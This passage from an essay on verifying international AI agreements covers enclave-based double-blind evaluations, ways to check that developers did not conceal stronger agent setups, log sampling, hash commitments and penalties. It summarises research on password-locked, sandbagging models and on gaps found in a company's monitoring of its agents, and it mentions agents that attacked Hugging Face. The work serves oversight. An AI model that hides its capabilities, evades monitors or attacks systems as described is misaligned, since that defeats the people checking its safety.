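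The second pilot, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, did involve real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents it as a way to avoid choosing between exposing the tester's prompts and exposing the developer's weights. The pilot ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested the model with prompts that no model had processed before, taken from the reserve set of the AILuminate benchmark. They covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in the local context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the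 weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's answers.

The pilot shows that two organisations are willing to trust an enclave with real secrets, but it had several limits:

- Google could not rewrite all of its model code in open-source components in time, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside could inspect or check against the approved list.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, so they could not confirm its hash for themselves.
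- Google's own services signed and verified the report on which the guarantee rests. Google was therefore the tested company, the cloud provider and part of the verification process.
- The test used one chip. The largest models need many chips working together, and the 2024 pilot's report warns that the timing of messages between chips could leak secrets.

The pilot also sent prompts to a model and collected answers, so it provides little evidence about running an agent with a strong scaffold. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to keep remote evaluations private, but did not know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. The pilot makes progress on that question. For an agreement between rival states, a further difficulty is that the pilots relied on chips from AMD, Intel and Nvidia. All three companies are American, and a Chinese inspectorate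 might not trust their assurances.

The parties also have to decide who may read the model's answers. If only the inspectorate can read them, it holds hazardous transcripts that the developer cannot monitor. If the enclave releases only a score, the transcripts stay safe, but inspectors can't tell whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because it kept writing its tool calls in the wrong format.

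### Choosing a form for each part of the setup

No single form of handover suits every part of a setup. For each part, the parties can ask what a thief could do with it and whether the inspector needs to read it or only run it.

| Part of the setup | What a thief could do with it | Suggested handover |
|---|---|---|
| Message formats, settings, serving instructions | Little without the model | Give the inspectorate a copy under a confidentiality agreement |
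| Scaffold code, prompts, table of failed attempts | Save a competitor months of work | Read on site, run in the sealed room, then destroy the copy |
| Fine-tuning data and practice environments for dangerous skills | Train another model to do harm | Read samples on site, and do any training on the developer's machines |
| Helpful-only model, known ways around the safeguards | Misuse the model or the public product | Use only inside the developer's premises, with no copy leaving |
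| Transcripts of successful dangerous tasks | Follow the instructions without any model | Keep in the sealed room until both sides agree to destroy them, and release only scores |

A test usually needs several of these parts, and the most sensitive one determines where the test is run. Most dangerous-capability tests need a helpful-only model, so they stay on the developer's premises. If inspectors run them on the developer's ordinary machines, they should assume the tasks can't be used again. A sealed room in the same building would protect both the model and the tasks, so it seems the best default, although nobody has yet shown that it works in practice. Enclaves could add a second layer there, but an inspectorate should not rely on them alone until someone has run an agent inside one, on many chips, with a verifier independent of the developer.

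Confidentiality agreements should cover everyone who enters the room and state the penalties for breaking them. Tlaie and Farrell warn that such safeguards must not weaken protection for whistleblowers. An inspector who finds a stronger setup than the developer declared must therefore be free to tell the inspectorate, even if the setup is secret.

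## How to check that nothing stronger was held back

Once the inspectorate has a working copy of the developer's setup, it still has to find out whether the developer knows a better one. The developer has declared that it doesn't, and one run with a higher score would disprove that. But no number of checks can fully prove a negative claim about what other people know. They can only make concealment harder and more likely to be discovered.

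Test scores alone won't show whether a developer held back a stronger model. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theory paper, proves that if a strong model exactly imitates a weaker one wherever the evaluator can observe it, no test of its behaviour can tell the two apart. If the imitation is imperfect, the evaluator can see that the models differ, but not that one of them is concealing anything.

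The same reasoning applies to a developer. If its best setup solves 54 of 100 hacking tasks but it hands over one that solves 45, its results will look exactly like those of a developer whose best is 45. In the paper, the evaluator can tell such cases apart only if the imitation is imperfect or there is evidence the examinee doesn't control. An inspectorate therefore needs to examine the developer's records, machines and staff as well as its scores.

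### Testing blind, then with the disclosed setup

The first check adds a step to the two rounds of testing that protect against a decoy, in which the inspectorate runs its own setup and then the developer's. The developer should deposit a sealed copy of its setup before the first round. Otherwise, if the tests run on the developer's machines, it could read the tasks and substitute a setup that does badly on them.

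If the sealed setup scores well below the inspectorate's own, the developer has either supplied a decoy or made little effort. An honest developer's setup will usually score higher than the inspectorate's, but roughly equal scores aren't suspicious in themselves, since METR found no advantage from using two companies' own coding tools.

A developer can most easily evade the check by handing over its second-best setup. If that raises the score from 31 to 45, the developer looks cooperative. The inspectorate can make this harder by also running its own setup and the developer's on a neighbouring skill that the agreement does not limit. Suppose the developer's setup beats the inspectorate's by 20 points on ordinary programming but by only two on hacking. The two skills overlap a great deal, so the developer should explain the difference. Its staff may never have tuned anything for hacking. In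 that case, the table of failed attempts would show little work on hacking, and the developer may have breached its duty to search.

### Reproducing the developer's own scores

Next, the inspectorate picks some of the developer's reported results and reruns them. *Silent Updates* (2026), a study of how companies disclose changes to models after release, set three conditions for linking a published safety evaluation to the model that customers now use. The evaluation must identify the exact version, outsiders must still have access to that version, and the description must be detailed enough for them to repeat the test. An agreement could set the same conditions for internal results. It could also require developers to keep every tested version for a year, so that they can't answer questions about an awkward score by saying that the model no longer exists.

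If a developer reports its scores honestly, reruns should come out higher about as often as lower. If the inspectorate reruns 20 results and 16 come out higher than the developer reported, the developer may have been understating its scores, because chance alone would produce 16 or more higher results only about six times in a thousand. Newer software could also have raised all the scores.

This check misses any result that the developer never reported, and the developer's managers may not know about such a result either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for involving internal auditors. The scores reflect published commitments, not actual practice, but some of these companies may have nobody whose job is to notice that a team's best result is missing.

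### The scaffolds in products and in internal use

A developer's products are easy to check because anyone can buy them. The inspectorate can take the scaffold from the developer's best coding product, attach the helpful-only model and run the held-out tasks. If this combination beats the "strongest known setup", the declaration is false, whatever the reason. A company can't easily evade the check by selling a weak product, because it would lose customers. An honest developer's product scaffold will usually score about the same as the disclosed setup or somewhat lower.

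A developer may never release its strongest scaffold. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit can find a company's flagship system well controlled but miss something riskier elsewhere, such as an internal research model or a tool with wider permissions. Inspectors should therefore ask which scaffolds the developer's staff use for their own work.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see whether anything stronger was held back. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend giving them the same access as employees who do similar work, plus anything else they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. The paper is mainly about how companies manage their own AI agents, but the same access would reveal a scaffold that half the engineers prefer to the disclosed one. To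 hide its best setup from these evaluators, a developer would have to confine it to a small team or move the work elsewhere. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists the second method, in which an organisation that isn't registered as an AI developer does the work.

### Sampling the evaluation log

The developer's evaluation log should contain a record of every test its staff ran. Suppose it lists 10,000 runs and 2% of them show a concealed better setup. If f is that share and inspectors read n runs chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one is

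1 − (1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

If the log is truthful, inspectors can sort it by score and see the 54 at the top, so they don't need to sample it. Sampling is for finding runs that somebody filed under a harmless name or with the wrong score, which inspectors can recognise only by reading the transcript. Even then they will miss some. If they recognise half of these runs, the share of the log they can identify as mislabelled falls to 1%, and the chance of finding one falls to 63%.

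Reading transcripts also takes time and money. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine. According to Charnock and colleagues, the visit grew from two planned days to six, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. A hundred transcripts are manageable, especially if developers use a standard format, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends.

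This calculation holds only if the log is complete. If the developer deletes nine out of ten of the incriminating runs, their share of the log falls to about 0.2%, and a sample of 100 runs has only an 18% chance of including one. Inspectors can partly make up for this by sampling runs in proportion to the computing power they used. If the remaining incriminating runs are long agentic tests that account for 2% of the computing power, the chance of picking one with each draw goes back to 2%.

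To find deleted runs, the inspectorate has to compare the log with records of what the chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how inspectors could check that declared uses of computing power were what the developer claimed, and then that there were no undeclared uses. Its methods are for projects that occupy thousands of chips for months, and elicitation runs are far smaller. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on computing and can account for all but 0.1% still has $1 million unexplained, enough for about twenty runs at the price of GPT-6 Astra's most expensive ARC-AGI-3 test. The inspectorate should therefore reconcile the computing accounts of each team that tests or tunes models, including any computing the team rents outside the company.

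An honest developer's logs have gaps too. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee discovered that a bug left the agents' helper agents unmonitored and that changing one setting could disguise where traffic came from. Neither vulnerability was previously known. An honest developer's gaps should be small and spread across all kinds of work. If the gaps cluster in the weeks when one team was testing hacking, inspectors should look more closely.

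### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a developer gains 100 from concealment and keeps that gain even if caught, perhaps because the model has already been on sale for months. If the chance of detection is p and the penalty is F, concealment is not worthwhile when pF is greater than 100. At p = 0.87, the penalty must exceed about 115.

| Share of logged runs that reveal the better setup | Chance that 100 random runs include one | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Penalty needed if the gain is 100 |
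|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 149 | 115 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 | 158 |
| 0.2% | 18% | 1,497 | 551 |
| None, because the runs are missing from the log | 0% | No number is enough | No penalty is enough |

If the inspectorate catches the developer early enough to take the gain away, the developer profits only when it isn't caught. The penalty then has to exceed only 100 × (1 − p) / p, or about 15, so fast detection can replace most of the penalty.

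For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine for misleading information is 3% of turnover, or €600 million. With an 87% chance of detection, that would deter concealment worth up to about €520 million, but delaying a leading model could cost more. A state is harder to fine, so an international penalty might be suspension of the model or loss of the state's right to inspect others.

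These calculations assume that the developer cares only about its average gain and believes the inspectorate's figure for p. A company that also fears for its reputation would be easier to deter.

### Dated commitments

A developer might edit its evaluation records after learning which model the inspectors will test. So that inspectors could detect this, the developer could send them a hash of the records every week. It would add a random string before hashing so that nobody could work out the contents by guessing. During an inspection, the developer would share the records and the random string, and inspectors would recompute the hash. It would not match if anyone had changed a score or deleted a run since the original was sent.

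*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, suggests using cryptographic commitments when a developer can't release everything, and hashing confidential plans before a test starts. A developer that has committed to running a hacking test then has to account for the result, even if it would rather not report the test.

A hash commitment can't reveal a run that nobody recorded or a score that was false when it was entered. The system that assigns chips could help by numbering every job before it starts and recording the score automatically, so that a missing record would leave a visible gap. An honest developer will have some missing records too, for instance because a server failed, but it can report the failure that week, before anyone asks. The numbering and hashing have to start when the agreement does, because a hash sent today can't show whether last year's log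 was altered before the hash was sent.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Some setups leave few records, so staff may be the only source. Inspectors should pick the people they interview from the log and the organisation chart, because a developer that chooses them can offer only those it has coached. Inspectors should also ask concrete questions, since "Which setup would you use if you needed the highest score by Friday?" is easier to answer than "Is your employer concealing anything?" An honest company's engineers will disagree about details and mention experiments missing from the table of failed attempts, so identical answers from ten people would be more worrying than some inconsistency.

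Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple and well precedented, but say it is unclear how effective they are. Interviews depend on how well the people involved can lie, and whistleblowing depends on their number and loyalty. If 20 people know about a concealed setup and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 64%, compared with 14% if only three people know. A developer can evade whistleblowing by keeping the group small, which is easier for a scaffold than for a large training project.

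*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that interviews and whistleblower programs could both be ready within a year. It recommends interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety, reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and protection for whistleblowers that might include asylum. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but a researcher in an authoritarian state would need much more protection. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also has the United States and China run their own verification through their intelligence services. Spies might learn of a concealed scaffold, but a state may be unable to reveal its evidence without exposing its source.

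The model clause's ban on penalising anyone for an answer will count for little until staff see it enforced.

### Fine-tuning by the inspectorate

The inspectorate can also fine-tune the model itself, which gives it a lower bound on the model's capability that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. If the developer declares a best score of 45 and the inspectorate reaches 60 after a few days of fine-tuning, the developer either made little effort or is concealing something, because an honest developer that had tried fine-tuning should already have a score close to 60.

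Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested this check in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. One of their concerns was that a company might hide its models' abilities from auditors, as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. They deliberately hid models' abilities by training them to imitate a much weaker model when a password was missing. *The Elicitation Game* later hid abilities behind a password too. When an answer was a long text, such as a program, fine-tuning the password-locked models on one good example often recovered most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Poor examples recovered less, however many there were.

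Fine-tuning also worked best in *The Elicitation Game*, where attempts to steer the model by adjusting its internal signals failed. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) partly revised the finding about steering. On eleven password-locked models, a more precise adjustment recovered 94 to 101% of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, as much as fine-tuning did. This method failed on models with additional training that disrupts their internal processing when the password is missing.

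This method needs an example of the model performing honestly, which an inspector may not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) avoids the need for one by writing the start of the model's answer, which partly recovers the hidden ability. It points out that an evaluator who already knew the password wouldn't need to elicit anything.

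These studies show that fine-tuning can recover hidden ability, but not that it can identify which models are hiding it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this with a blind contest. One team prepared five models, two of which concealed their abilities. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to work out which models were doing so, without training any of them. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two that concealed their abilities and wrongly flagging all three that did not. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

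Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to one of the test's own questions restored the full performance of every concealing model. Training on tasks where the models weren't holding back didn't help. But fine-tuning on the test question sometimes improved honest models too. An inspectorate should therefore fine-tune on tasks very similar to the test and count the higher score, but not treat the improvement as proof of concealment.

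The contest used few models, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without being deliberately trained to. Redwood Research notes that fine-tuning on human examples may fail if the model's best strategies are unlike anything a person would do. For this check, password-locked models are at least a reasonable stand-in for a dishonest developer's model, which would also have been deliberately trained to hide its capabilities.

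Fine-tuning can't find a concealed scaffold because, as Greenblatt and colleagues note, it doesn't estimate what a model gains from tools or surrounding software. It therefore complements the search of logs and products. The developer could also cheat by offering a fine-tuning service that trains the model less than inspectors requested. Inspectors can test the service by first using it to teach the model something harmless and measurable, such as an invented code.

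### When the public does better

Some concealed setups will surface later, when the developer releases them or outsiders find them independently. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a company might argue that a model can't help cyberattackers. The argument has to include a written procedure for revising it when circumstances change and evidence that the company will monitor threats after release. An inspectorate could similarly retest a model whenever a published result on comparable tasks beats the developer's declared best by, say, ten points.

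Inspectors should also have the right to investigate after a test. If a developer releases a much stronger scaffold within six months, inspectors could ask for its version history to see when it first worked. A developer could wait out the six months, but scaffolds change so quickly that the delayed one would lose much of its value.

When outsiders get stronger results from a model than an honest developer did, the developer will often be the first to report it, because the agreement requires it to. Outsiders can do much better even when the developer hid nothing, as Google's scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo showed. Redwood Research cautions that rerunning tests helps only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers. Once the weights are public, a retest can show that the first result was too low, but nobody can withdraw the model.

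### How much each package of checks proves

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be. Audits at lower levels can detect unintentional misstatements but are less likely to detect fraud. The levels cover a company's whole approach to safety, so they only roughly match the checks described here.

| Package of checks | Closest level | What it could catch | What could still escape |
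|---|---|---|---|
| Blind test, repeat with the disclosed setup, signed statement | AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | A weak decoy; dangerous abilities that standard methods reveal | Any deliberate concealment |
| The above, plus reproduced scores, product comparison, log samples, interviews and the inspectorate's own fine-tuning | AAL-2, several months | Carelessness; selective reporting of results | Runs outside the log; sophisticated or long-running fraud |
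| The above, plus continuous access to logs and compute accounts, dated commitments, and authority to question anyone | AAL-3, several years | Most concealment | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| The above, plus logging that reveals tampering, several independent teams, unannounced visits and rewards for whistleblowers | AAL-4, continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

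Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

They associate AAL-4 with arms control and think that verifying cooperation between the United States and China may require it. But in January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible. They thought that if large investments began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. An agreement signed before AAL-3 is ready would have to rely on AAL-2 with additions such as dated commitments. That should be enough to expose a careless developer and make concealment risky for a company whose staff might talk. It would not satisfy a government that expects its rival to cheat with help from the rival's security services.

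AAL-2 also assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. Inspectors can rely less on the first assumption if they draw samples at random and check them against compute accounts, but the second is what this inspection has to test. A report at this level should therefore say "we found no stronger setup" and list what the inspectors examined, instead of stating that none exists.

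### Telling concealment from ignorance

Suppose the inspectorate thinks that one developer in ten is concealing something. A month after a test, a public user beats one developer's declared best by ten points. The inspectorate would expect to see this with 60% of the concealing developers and 20% of the honest ones (these figures are invented). The chance that this developer was concealing something rises to

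(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%

This is grounds for a closer look, but three out of four developers in this position are honest. Inspectors might then find a log entry from before the handover showing that the same setup got the same score. If half of concealing developers leave such a trace, and only 1% of honest ones do because somebody forgot to mention a run, the chance of concealment rises to about 94%. The calculation treats the two findings as independent. Dated records matter so much because they can show that the developer probably knew about the higher score before the handover, which the public score alone could not show.

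Inspectors can then ask who knew about the stronger setup and what those people answered on the developer's questionnaire. If one engineer tried it once and forgot it, the omission was probably a mistake. A mistake is hard to believe if her manager saw the score, the disclosed setup scored just below the limit, and somebody renamed the run.

### What should follow

When a breach is suspected, the agreement should treat whether the model is over the limit and whether the developer breached its duty as separate questions. Inspectors can answer the first within days by retesting the model with the better setup, and they can restrict a model that fails without knowing anyone's motives. Answering the second may take months.

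| What the inspectorate finds | Consequence for the model | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the developer knew the better setup | Retest; the new score counts | None |
| Somebody knew, but the developer had asked everyone and hands the setup over at once | Retest; the new score counts | A better questionnaire, no penalty |
| The developer knew nothing stronger because it barely searched | Lower limit until someone has done the search | Penalty for breaching the minimum search |
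| The developer refuses access to records or staff | Treated as over the limit until the developer cooperates | Penalty for a procedural breach |
| Someone responsible for the declaration knew and left the setup out | Pass withdrawn, then a retest | Full penalty, and larger samples at later inspections |
| The model itself held back, unknown to the developer | Retest after fine-tuning | None |

The rule on refusals has a precedent in nuclear non-proliferation. Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate there can be presumed to indicate a real violation, and that an agreement can also define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. Without such a rule, a developer with something to hide would do better to refuse inspectors than to let them in.

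The inspectorate should first present its evidence to the developer in private, require it to preserve all its logs, and allow a few days for a reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, inspectors can read every run from the relevant weeks and interview the people named in them. The next step could be the sequence Charnock and colleagues describe for embedded evaluators, in which concerns go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and then to a government body. Between states, the last step would be a joint commission.

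The inspectorate should not accuse a developer of holding back until it has evidence that the developer knew the model could score higher. Measurement errors led the United States to make mistaken accusations over Soviet nuclear tests, and an AI inspectorate will make such errors too. If it treated every higher score as proof that the developer had lied, developers would have good reason to stop reporting improvements they had honestly missed.
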